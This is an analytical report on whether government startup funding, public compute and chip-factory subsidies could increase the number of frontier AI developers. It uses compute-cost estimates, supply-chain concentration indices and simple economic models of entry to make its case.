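# Government funding and chip-manufacturing capacity as tools against concentration in frontier AI development

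## What it takes to train a frontier model, and the three policy tools

A frontier AI model is among the most capable at the time. Training one takes a very large amount of computing power (compute), and only a few companies can pay for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known frontier developers. Governments and researchers have proposed three public measures that might allow more companies to develop frontier models: money for AI startups, state-funded compute, and support for factories that make advanced chips. How much each measure can help depends on what the compute is used for and where it comes from.

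### What the compute is for

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the easiest of the three for governments to steer because chips are physical objects that a supplier can sell to one buyer and withhold from another, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share.

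The first large use of compute is pretraining. Developers start with a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and run trillions of short pieces of text (tokens) through it. The network predicts each next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and shifts the weights slightly so that the error shrinks. A standard rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic:

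C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For each token, training uses two operations per weight to make the prediction and four to work out the correction.

By the formula, training a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the run would need about 42 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would finish in roughly three months. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost a little over $100 million. This example shows the order of magnitude, though developers have stopped publishing the sizes of their best models and frontier runs in 2026 are probably larger.

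A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers, or have people rate its answers and adjust its weights to produce more of the kind people prefer. They also give it problems whose solutions a computer can check, let it make many attempts at each, and reinforce whatever led to the successful ones. Much of the compute in this later training goes into producing the attempts.

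Neither stage accounts for most of what a frontier developer spends on research. Before committing months of cluster time to one design, a company tests many designs at smaller scale, in what are called derisking runs. It also uses models to generate training data for other models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it, roughly 10%, paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The estimate covers one company in one year, though Epoch AI has since found the same pattern at other developers.

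A government that budgets for only one training run leaves out most of the cost of developing a frontier model. But much of the money at the frontier goes into finding out what works, and a competitor who learns this from others can skip many of the failed experiments. Epoch AI also concludes that such a competitor could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. Catching up with last year's frontier may therefore cost far less than setting this year's.

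The last use of compute is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. One answer costs very little, but hundreds of millions can together cost more than training did, according to the AI Now Institute's *What is “compute”, and why does it matter?* The balance varies between companies and over time. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and that, by the company's own estimate, less than a third of that went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to research and development. Inference is also the use that brings in revenue, which an incumbent (an established developer) can spend on its next model. An entrant, a company still trying to reach the frontier, has few customers and must find the money elsewhere.

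### From lithography machine to rented hour

The compute comes from chips made through a long industrial chain. The H100 is a convenient example because analysts measure stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Newer chips have overtaken the H100, but they are made through the same chain.

Nvidia's engineers design the chip with specialised software. Designing a chip takes hundreds of millions of dollars and years of work by thousands of engineers, according to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a 2025 background note for competition authorities from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Nvidia owns no factory, so it sends the finished design to a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry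 for the H100 and nearly all other AI chips.

A chip factory, or fab, needs lithography machines to print circuits. Each machine shines light through optics onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, leaving the pattern of one layer of the circuit. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, which has less than a tenth the wavelength of the light used in older machines. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that use it.

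In the fab, TSMC prints a layer, etches it and deposits new material, repeating these steps dozens of times over about three months. Each wafer yields a few dozen processors of the H100's size. AI training depends heavily on the most advanced processes in volume production, which the industry calls the leading edge. The AI Now Institute estimates that a large model would cost at least 33 times as much to build on AI chips from older processes. A new fab for car or washing-machine chips therefore does not help frontier AI development.

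The processor also needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin memory chips connected by vertical wires, and it delivers data many times faster than ordinary computer memory. Three firms make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In the next step, advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring, so that data travel only millimetres between them. Separate contractors traditionally packaged chips, but the OECD notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel now do more of this work themselves for advanced chips. The finished package is an AI accelerator. Each one needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits how many the industry can ship.

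Server makers then put the accelerators into servers, usually eight H100s in each, and a data-centre operator installs the servers in racks. The data centre supplies electricity, cooling and a fast network that lets thousands of chips work on one model at once. In early 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to turn delivered hardware into revenue-generating capacity, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

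At the end of the supply chain, cloud companies sell time on the chips. The biggest sellers are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google and Meta mostly own the compute on which they train their models, and Google designs its own accelerators. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, which puts both companies in an awkward position. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors, and that they might serve their own needs first in a shortage (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A new entrant has to deal with the same suppliers and has less to offer them.

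The price of compute depends on the length of the contract. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, and gave this as the main reason for its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Most startups cannot commit to paying for many years, so they pay the higher short-term price.

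### What competing costs in 2026

OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, up from roughly $30 million in 2017. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave both figures in court in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Anthropic is smaller but growing faster. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

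Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That fleet could complete the hypothetical training run above, which uses 20,000 chips for three months, in about a day.

These totals overstate the cost of entry because they include the cost of serving very large numbers of users. Anthropic's half-year figures give a better idea of research costs. If most of the $8.9 billion went to research and development, Anthropic spent more than $4.4 billion on it in six months. An entrant building on others' work could spend less, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much less.

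The growth of frontier developers' compute spending is harder on public budgets than its current level. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending is roughly tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. If this growth continues, a government programme that matches OpenAI's current spending but takes two years to deliver will equal one ninth of OpenAI's spending by the time it is ready. The trend may well not hold, because compute production cannot triple or quadruple for ever, but the incumbents are planning for much more growth. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure, by Nolan's account. In a presentation prepared in July, OpenAI projected compute and infrastructure costs of about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

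### The three tools

Each of the three public measures acts on a different part of this system.

Governments can fund AI startups directly through grants, loans, tax relief or share purchases. This lets the companies spend more on staff, data or chips, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips. Governments usually justify the funding as a way to promote economic growth and to have AI companies of their own.

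Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns, rents or pays for and allocates to chosen users. They get time on the chips, usually free or at a discount, and the government's money goes to whoever builds the supercomputer or rents out the capacity, which can be a hyperscaler. The official purpose is usually to give researchers access. The AI Now Institute notes that in the years before 2023, the largest university model used only 1% of the compute of the largest industry model.

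Governments support fabs with grants, tax credits and low-interest loans to companies such as TSMC, Intel, Samsung and Micron. This changes where chips are made and, after some years of construction, may change how many are made. No AI developer receives any of the money. Officially, the support is meant to secure the chip supply in case war or disaster cuts off Taiwan, and to create manufacturing jobs.

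Reducing concentration, meaning the degree to which a few companies control frontier AI development, is at most a secondary aim of these policies. Sastry and colleagues say compute policy could redistribute AI development within and between countries, and the OECD suggests that competition authorities might advocate public compute to help smaller firms overcome economies of scale. The AI Now Institute warns, however, that access to computing infrastructure will not by itself change the market forces that produced the concentration. Either way, a programme can meet its own goals, such as filling a supercomputer with university projects or opening a fab on schedule, without changing the number of frontier developers.

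### Where the proposals came from

The official purposes of these policies reflect their origins. In March 2020 John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University called for a national research cloud because American academics could no longer afford the compute that company researchers had. Congress responded with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, and a pilot version opened in January 2024. According to the AI Now Institute, an early version of the plan would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the large cloud companies, which would have conflicted with any aim of weakening them. Fab subsidies grew out of pandemic chip shortages that halted car factories and rising worry about dependence on Taiwan. The United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, and the European Union followed with its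 own Chips Act in 2023. Frontier AI became an explicit goal only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The European Union opened its public supercomputers to AI startups in 2024 and in February 2025 announced "AI gigafactories", much larger sites for training the most advanced models. Britain promised public investment in domestic AI companies the same year through a new Sovereign AI Unit. In August 2025 the US government converted chip subsidies for Intel into a shareholding of about 10%.

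## What counts as excessive concentration and how it is measured

Whether there are too few frontier developers depends first on how one counts them, and recent counts range from five to 47. "Concentration" can also mean several different things, and a company can look dominant by one measure but barely appear in another. For example, OpenAI probably uses more AI chips than any other developer but owns very few of them.

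### Five meanings of concentration

Most discussions of market power are about shares of model use, or how customers divide their requests or spending among developers. A count of frontier developers includes every company able to build frontier models, regardless of how many customers it has. Compute ownership shows who holds the chips and can decide who rents them, while compute use shows who runs research, training and inference on them. Analysts can also total any of these measures by country, which treats ten competing American companies as a single unit.

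Even the number of frontier developers is hard to establish. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports that the number of developers working on language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Most of these are far from the frontier. The OECD also counts developers with at least one model that no competitor beats on quality at the same price, and that number rose from two to eight in three years. This count includes developers of cheap, less capable models as well as the best ones. Epoch AI, which estimates how much compute the leading developers use, has so far covered five.

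### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Economists usually condense market shares into one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI):

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one firm's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. For example, one firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms.

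US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, from the 2023 merger guidelines, illustrates this with markets of five equal firms, which score 2,000, and six, which score 1,667. The agencies raised the threshold in 2010 and later restored the older, stricter one. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remain in effect.

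The threshold is a tool for judging mergers. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, though the merging companies can try to rebut that presumption. A company that grows large without buying a competitor does not trigger the presumption, however high the index goes. The agencies must define the market before they can calculate shares, and for AI this is the hardest step.

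### The supply chain on one scale

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for each layer of the AI supply chain. The last column below shows 10,000 divided by each score.

| Market | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
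| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

Concentration rises steeply from the models to the machines that make the chips. The scores for packaging and lithography hardly depend on the method used because, in each, one firm has nearly the whole market. The score of 8,100 is the square of a 90% market share. Akimitsu's cloud figure is less exact because it uses cloud revenue as a proxy for computing capacity.

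Even for accelerators, a very concentrated layer, the definition of the market can greatly change the measured concentration. Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86% of them, which alone would give an HHI of about 7,400. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts the total sold by all makers at roughly 20 million. Nvidia's share is only about two thirds on this count because the total includes Google's own chips. Adding Google's share of almost 20% gives an HHI of roughly 4,600, still far above the threshold.

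The figure for model use is the least reliable in the table. It is based on a single day of data (20 July 2026) from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from nearly every company. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) explain in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that the data exclude large enterprises with negotiated contracts and everyone who uses the AI companies' own consumer products. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text, so they are the buyers most likely to use models from several companies.

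OpenRouter is also small compared with the whole market. It handled 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026, while Google alone was already processing more than 3.2 quadrillion a month in May, or about 740 trillion a week, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI* (2026), acknowledges that its data miss some usage elsewhere but still calls the platform representative. That is hard to accept, because Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026 and are unlikely to have anything near that share of a market in which OpenAI serves around a billion people.

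*The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out that OpenRouter also misses models that people run on their own machines, and including them would probably make use look more dispersed. But counting tokens gives those from cheap and expensive models equal weight, and Zhang and colleagues found that the ten largest model versions took 88% of paid revenue on the platform in a typical week. An HHI of 1,150 therefore describes one unusually competitive part of the market, and nobody has published shares for the whole.

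Akimitsu also measured concentration among developers by counting how many models each organisation had on an Epoch AI list of frontier models. By firm, the index was about 490 in 2025, the same as if some twenty developers had each released an equal number of models. The list contains 164 models for that year, so its definition of the frontier is broad. Counting releases also gives a company with ten small models ten times the share of a company with one very large model.

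By country, the same index is 5,539 for 2026, up from about 2,977 in 2023. The 2026 value rests on only 23 models released up to July, and Akimitsu treats it as provisional. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of a little over 4,000. Either way, the index is many times higher by country than by firm. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) argues that concentration by country is a problem in its own right. Most countries cannot train a leading model, and competition among foreign firms does not give them that ability.

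### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Compute data avoid some of these problems because they weight each chip by its computing power, regardless of which model runs on it. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

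Epoch AI gives no HHI for ownership, but we can use these numbers to estimate its range. If the other four hyperscalers divided their 46% equally, the five would have an HHI of about 1,150. The most uneven split possible, with Google still the largest owner, gives about 1,700. Concentration by firm is therefore below the US threshold, though it is rising. All five companies are American, so the HHI by country is at least 71², or about 5,000.

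Ranking developers by compute use gives a different order because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, and Google and Meta need many of theirs for other work, such as choosing which posts and ads people see. Epoch AI estimated how much compute each of five developers used in December 2025, with a range it considers 90% likely to contain the true value. The last two columns are calculated from its central estimates.

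| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Share among the five | Share of 16 million worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

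The ranges are wide because developers rarely say which chips they have. For OpenAI, Epoch AI took the 1.9 gigawatts that the company said its data centres drew and converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales. For Anthropic, it relied mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how much of their parent companies' compute they receive, which neither parent publishes.

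### One set of chips, two verdicts

Suppose first that the market consists of these five developers. Squaring their shares gives:

809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101 ≈ 2,220

That is well above 1,800. Now suppose that the market is all the AI compute in operation worldwide, which Epoch AI puts at about 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take three months to install. The same five developers then contribute:

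119 + 98 + 55 + 39 + 15 ≈ 325

The other users of compute would add to the second figure, but only a little if they are numerous and small. The developers have not changed, but the total is about 2.6 times larger, so each developer's share is about 2.6 times smaller and each squared share almost seven times smaller.

Uncertainty about the chips matters much less than this choice. The index for five firms cannot fall below 2,000, however they divide the market. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom of theirs, the index would be only about 2,800. With a six-month installation delay, the worldwide total falls to about 12 million, and the five contribute about 580 points to the index instead of 325.

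A market should include whatever buyers can realistically switch to, so the right boundary depends on who is buying. For an entrant looking for chips to rent, the wider market is more accurate, because owners do move chips between uses. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A company that needs the most capable model available has far fewer options, so the narrow market describes its position better. Even then, compute is only an input, and a developer's share of it may differ from its share of customers.

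The boundary of the narrow market is also uncertain. Epoch AI (2026) considers the leading Chinese labs frontier developers too, but it began with the largest American ones because it knows that industry better. Adding small developers with a combined total of about 680,000 H100-equivalents to the five would bring the index below 1,800. Chinese companies own about a million, though not all of them belong to AI labs.

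By the same arithmetic, public support that created a sixth developer with as much compute as SpaceXAI would lower the index from about 2,220 to about 1,920, which is still highly concentrated by the US standard. An entrant with 20,000 H100s, enough for the hypothetical three-month training run described earlier, would lower it by only about 15 points, even though it might build a very good model.

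### When concentration becomes excessive

US agencies use the 1,800 threshold to help decide which mergers to examine, but it does not show when concentration is harmful enough to justify public spending. People who call AI too concentrated may worry about high prices, weak innovation, dependence on single suppliers or political power, and these problems do not always occur together.

In one hypothetical market, five companies each hold 20% and compete fiercely for every customer. Its HHI is 2,000. In another, a leader holds 40% and thirty followers hold 2% each, for an HHI of 1,720. The followers' models are almost as good as the leader's, much as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. By the US threshold, only the first market is highly concentrated.

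Prices would probably be low in both markets. The five rivals undercut one another, though five companies could tacitly agree to stop competing more easily than thirty-one could. The leader in the other market can charge extra only for its model's small advantage, because buyers have thirty close alternatives.

Actual prices have fallen fast. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of model prices dropped by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Zhang and colleagues found an even steeper fall on OpenRouter, about 70% a year, driven by new models rather than price cuts on existing ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found open-source models 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence. But the OECD notes that a customer's total bill can still rise, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their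 own, use far more tokens. Some of today's prices may also be too low to last, given Anthropic's recent operating loss.

Innovation should be strong among the five rivals, since any company that stops improving loses its customers. Innovation is harder to predict with one leader and many followers. Close followers give the leader a reason to keep improving, but if they mostly copy, the leader earns less from the research it pays for.

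The best evidence from the real market is how quickly models lose their position. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model version loses half its share of OpenRouter revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, and that newer models from other companies take about four fifths of what it loses. Developers are much more durable than their models, since the capability a company carries over into its next versions loses only about 40 to 50% of its value in a year, by the same estimates. The same few companies can therefore stay on top even when individual models are quickly replaced.

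Dependence on single suppliers can be severe in either market. If every developer needs chips that TSMC has packaged, an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan stops them all, whether the market has five rivals or one leader and thirty followers. A higher price for a scarce input may do little damage by comparison. Akimitsu shows that a price rise passes through in proportion to the input's share of total cost, so doubling the price of something that makes up 1% of a chip's cost makes the chip about 1% more expensive. But losing the input can halt production. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

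For countries without their own developers, the suppliers' nationality also matters. Five suppliers competing fiercely can offer good prices, but if they are all in one country, its government can cut off access to all of them. The OECD notes that these countries can still gain from using AI while remaining exposed to service disruptions and export controls.

Political power is the least closely related to market shares. Companies that compete for customers can still lobby together for rules that suit them all, and a very large company can have influence with a modest share of each of its markets. The OECD warns that dominant firms active in several layers of the supply chain could exert undue influence on regulation. A government worried mainly about political power would look at companies' absolute size and their ties to officials, and would not be reassured by falling prices.

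The OECD's 2026 assessment was mixed for similar reasons. It found a dynamic market for models, with falling prices and frequent changes of leader, but also structural risks it called "real, persistent and expected to intensify". Most of these risks lie in chips, cloud services and companies that combine several layers. A firm that sells computing power, models and finished products can favour its own products and services, making entry harder even while prices fall. The OECD is also concerned about selective access to the best models, and cites Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos models only to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons.

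The OECD's own test is whether the market stays contestable, meaning that new companies can enter and customers can switch easily. The OECD recommends easier access to data, compute and skills, and warns that acting early may hamper innovation while acting late may let concentration become entrenched. An index of current market shares measures contestability poorly because it covers only companies that have already entered. The rise from two to eight developers on the OECD's price-quality frontier is more direct evidence, but a developer can reach that frontier with a cheap model that cost far less to train than the most capable ones.

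## The argument that cheaper inputs bring more frontier developers

The case for using startup money, public compute or new fabs against concentration rests on four premises:

1. The cost of compute is what keeps entrants out.
2. The measure lowers that cost for entrants more than for incumbents.
3. The entrants it helps reach the frontier and stay there.
4. Having more frontier developers makes concentration less harmful.

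The argument needs all four premises. If the real barrier is a lack of skilled staff, cheap chips will go to companies that cannot use them well. If incumbents get the same discount, they can use it to move further ahead. The last premise depends partly on whether having more frontier developers would be safer, which the economics of entry cannot settle. Simple models of costs, prices and growth are enough to test the first three.

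### What keeps entrants out

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, made the standard economic case that entry is difficult. A developer pays for compute, data and staff before it sells anything, and afterwards each answer costs very little. Its average cost therefore falls as it sells more:

average cost = F ÷ q + c

Here F is the cost of developing the model, q is the quantity sold and c is the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $1 per million tokens to run. A developer that sells a quadrillion tokens has an average cost of $2 per million, and one that sells a tenth as many has an average cost of $11 per million. The same model can write code and plan holidays with only small adjustments, so a developer can spread F over many products. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable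 models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve everyone more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where chips and engineers are easier to get.

Fourteen months later, in their revised paper *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all other models in 2023. They also noted that xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding, and took this as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough. They kept the scale argument but now applied it to the future. The cost of a frontier model was rising so fast, they argued, that a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer developers.

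In its simplest form, the theoretical case for cheaper compute is that it lowers the cost of staying at the frontier, so the market can support more developers. If customers together pay M a year above the cost of serving them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer F a year, the market can support at most M ÷ F developers. With M at $60 billion and F at $10 billion, the maximum is six. If F triples while M only doubles, the maximum falls to four. A public measure that then cut F by a third would bring it back to six.

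Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. So far revenue has roughly kept up with costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, about 3.5 times as much as at the start of the year. The two companies' compute spending is growing three- to fourfold a year. The revenue total is somewhat inflated, because Anthropic counts the cut that cloud companies keep when they resell its models, and its growth has since slowed. Still, the market as a whole does not seem to be running out of money for frontier development. Entrants face difficulty because so much of that money goes to two companies. You and Bye found that every other company devoted to developing models had revenue below $1 billion a year at last report.

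The ratio also treats F as fixed, but the cost of the frontier depends on how much the leaders choose to spend. If compute becomes a third cheaper, incumbents can buy 50% more of it for the same money, and an entrant would also need 50% more to match them.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best statistical evidence on how much of the barrier to frontier development is compute. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and uses each model's training compute, release period and developer to predict its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute accounted for about a third of the differences in scores across all the models, but for 80 to 90% of performance among the best ones. The compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period.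 Efficient methods mattered much more for small models, which the best developers could train with as little as one sixtieth of the compute that small, unknown developers needed.

These results support the view that developers need a great deal of compute to reach the frontier, but they don't show that compute is enough. The companies that trained the largest models also had engineers who could run jobs that large, and the regression cannot fully separate the effect of compute from the effect of that expertise. The data also end before developers began to put very large amounts of compute into the later stages of training, which the standard formula for pretraining compute leaves out.

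Compute is only part of the cost of developing a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that chips and related hardware make up half to two thirds of the total, and research staff a quarter to a half. By these figures, halving the price of hardware would reduce the total by 25 to 33%. The same paper argues that an entrant also needs the leading companies' accumulated know-how, which money alone does not buy.

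People carry most of that know-how. Sastry and colleagues point out that the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as others already had. Training an engineer for frontier work takes years, so higher pay hardly increases the number of such engineers in the short run. If several governments fund entrants at once, some of the money will probably just raise salaries. But Korinek and Vipra observe that researchers prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious work, and that companies use access to compute to recruit them. Public compute could therefore help an entrant hire.

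Access to data is also unequal. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while other developers depend on websites that are increasingly restricting access. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawler. Developers can use models to generate training data instead, but this requires more compute.

Cheap compute does much less to help a new developer reach customers. In November 2024, people comparing answers on a public leaderboard preferred OpenAI's best model to fourth-placed Anthropic's only about 58% of the time, yet OpenAI had far more users and revenue. Many customers stayed with the product they already used out of habit. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists further advantages of a company that already owns a cloud platform and popular software.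 Such a company can reserve scarce chips, offer developers free credits and build its own model into products that people use every day.

Revenue links all these barriers, because incumbents use it to buy the compute for their next models. Korinek and Vipra add that a developer with better models can use them to speed up its own research. A grant can pay for an entrant's first model, but the entrant needs paying customers to fund the next.

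xAI's history fits this account. It had the money to buy its way into the top three, but its revenue was still below $1 billion a year before SpaceX took it over. Together with its later deal to rent a data centre to Anthropic, this suggests that xAI found compute easier to get than customers. Lack of compute is enough to keep a company out of frontier development, but removing that barrier leaves others in place.

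### Why a general price cut leaves shares unchanged

Even if cheaper compute is what entrants need most, making it cheaper for everyone can leave their position relative to incumbents unchanged.

Let developer i spend a budget Bᵢ on compute at price p. It gets Bᵢ ÷ p units. Its share of all compute is that amount divided by the total:

sᵢ = (Bᵢ ÷ p) ÷ (B₁ ÷ p + B₂ ÷ p + … + Bₙ ÷ p) = Bᵢ ÷ (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ)

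Lowering the price of compute does not change developers' shares of it if their spending stays the same. If a leader spends $50 billion and an entrant spends $1 billion, the entrant gets 2% as much compute as the leader at any price. Halving the price doubles the compute each gets and leaves the HHI for compute use unchanged.

Whether the cheaper compute brings in new developers depends on what entry requires. Suppose first that it requires a fixed amount K, such as the 42 million chip-hours of the hypothetical training run described earlier. A company can enter if

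Bᵢ ÷ p ≥ K, or Bᵢ ≥ p × K

A developer that needs about 42 million chip-hours would pay about $105 million at $2.50 per chip-hour and about $52 million at $1.25. More companies can afford the lower amount, so the price cut lets more of them enter.

Now suppose that entry requires a fixed fraction f of the leader's compute. With the leader's budget written as B_L, the condition becomes

Bᵢ ÷ p ≥ f × B_L ÷ p, or Bᵢ ≥ f × B_L

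The chip price cancels out again, so if f is one tenth and the leader spends $50 billion, an entrant needs $5 billion whatever chips cost.

Each condition fits a different kind of company. A company that wants to build a good legal assistant needs a certain level of capability, so the fixed amount is the right test. A frontier developer has to keep up with the best models, so the amount it needs rises as the leader improves. By November 2024, for example, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, which had been the frontier in 2023. But OpenAI's newest model was by then so much better that, on the leaderboard's scale, people would prefer it to the original about 71% of the time.

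Close followers may need only a small fraction f of the leader's compute, because performance rises slowly with compute. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. If a leader scores 80%, an otherwise identical developer with a tenth of its compute would score about 64%. If the leader scores 95%, the smaller developer would score almost 90%. However small f is, the price is irrelevant as long as f is fixed.

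Cheaper inputs also help the leading developers, which matters most for fab subsidies. If new fabs eventually make chips cheaper, OpenAI and Google will pay less too. Cheaper chips can therefore help more companies reach a given capability without increasing the number at the frontier.

### When cheaper compute does change the shares

The derivation assumes that everyone pays the same price for compute, but startups on short contracts often pay more, and companies that design their own chips may pay less. If an entrant pays 50% more per chip-hour than incumbents, then at the incumbents' price it could buy 50% more compute on the same budget. A government could make that price available by signing long contracts itself and passing the rate on to entrants.

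A subsidy limited to entrants increases their compute relative to the incumbents'. If the government pays a fraction σ of an entrant's bill, the entrant's budget buys Bᵢ ÷ ((1 − σ) × p), while the incumbents' purchases stay the same. For the entrant with $1 billion, a 50% subsidy doubles its compute, from 2% to 4% of the leader's. To reach 10%, it needs an 80% subsidy, which costs the government $4 billion a year. A direct grant of $4 billion spent entirely on compute would have the same effect. In theory, public compute or startup funding is therefore better than a general price cut, provided that incumbents are excluded.

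It is difficult to keep incumbents out of support meant for entrants, because a startup can qualify as an entrant while an incumbent owns part of it, supplies its compute and later hires its staff. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, Samsung and IBM among the investors in Mistral, a French developer, and found that large technology companies backed most other notable AI startups. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the employees of the startup Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence.

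Budgets may also respond to prices, in which case cheaper chips can widen the gap between a small company and an incumbent. Suppose a 1% fall in the price leads a buyer to purchase about ε% more compute. A company with a fixed grant has an ε of 1, since it spends the same amount whatever the price. An incumbent that can raise more money when compute becomes a better investment might have an ε of 1.5. When the price halves, the company with the grant gets twice as much compute and the incumbent gets 2.8 times as much. If the company with the grant began with 10% of the incumbent's compute, it now has about 7%.

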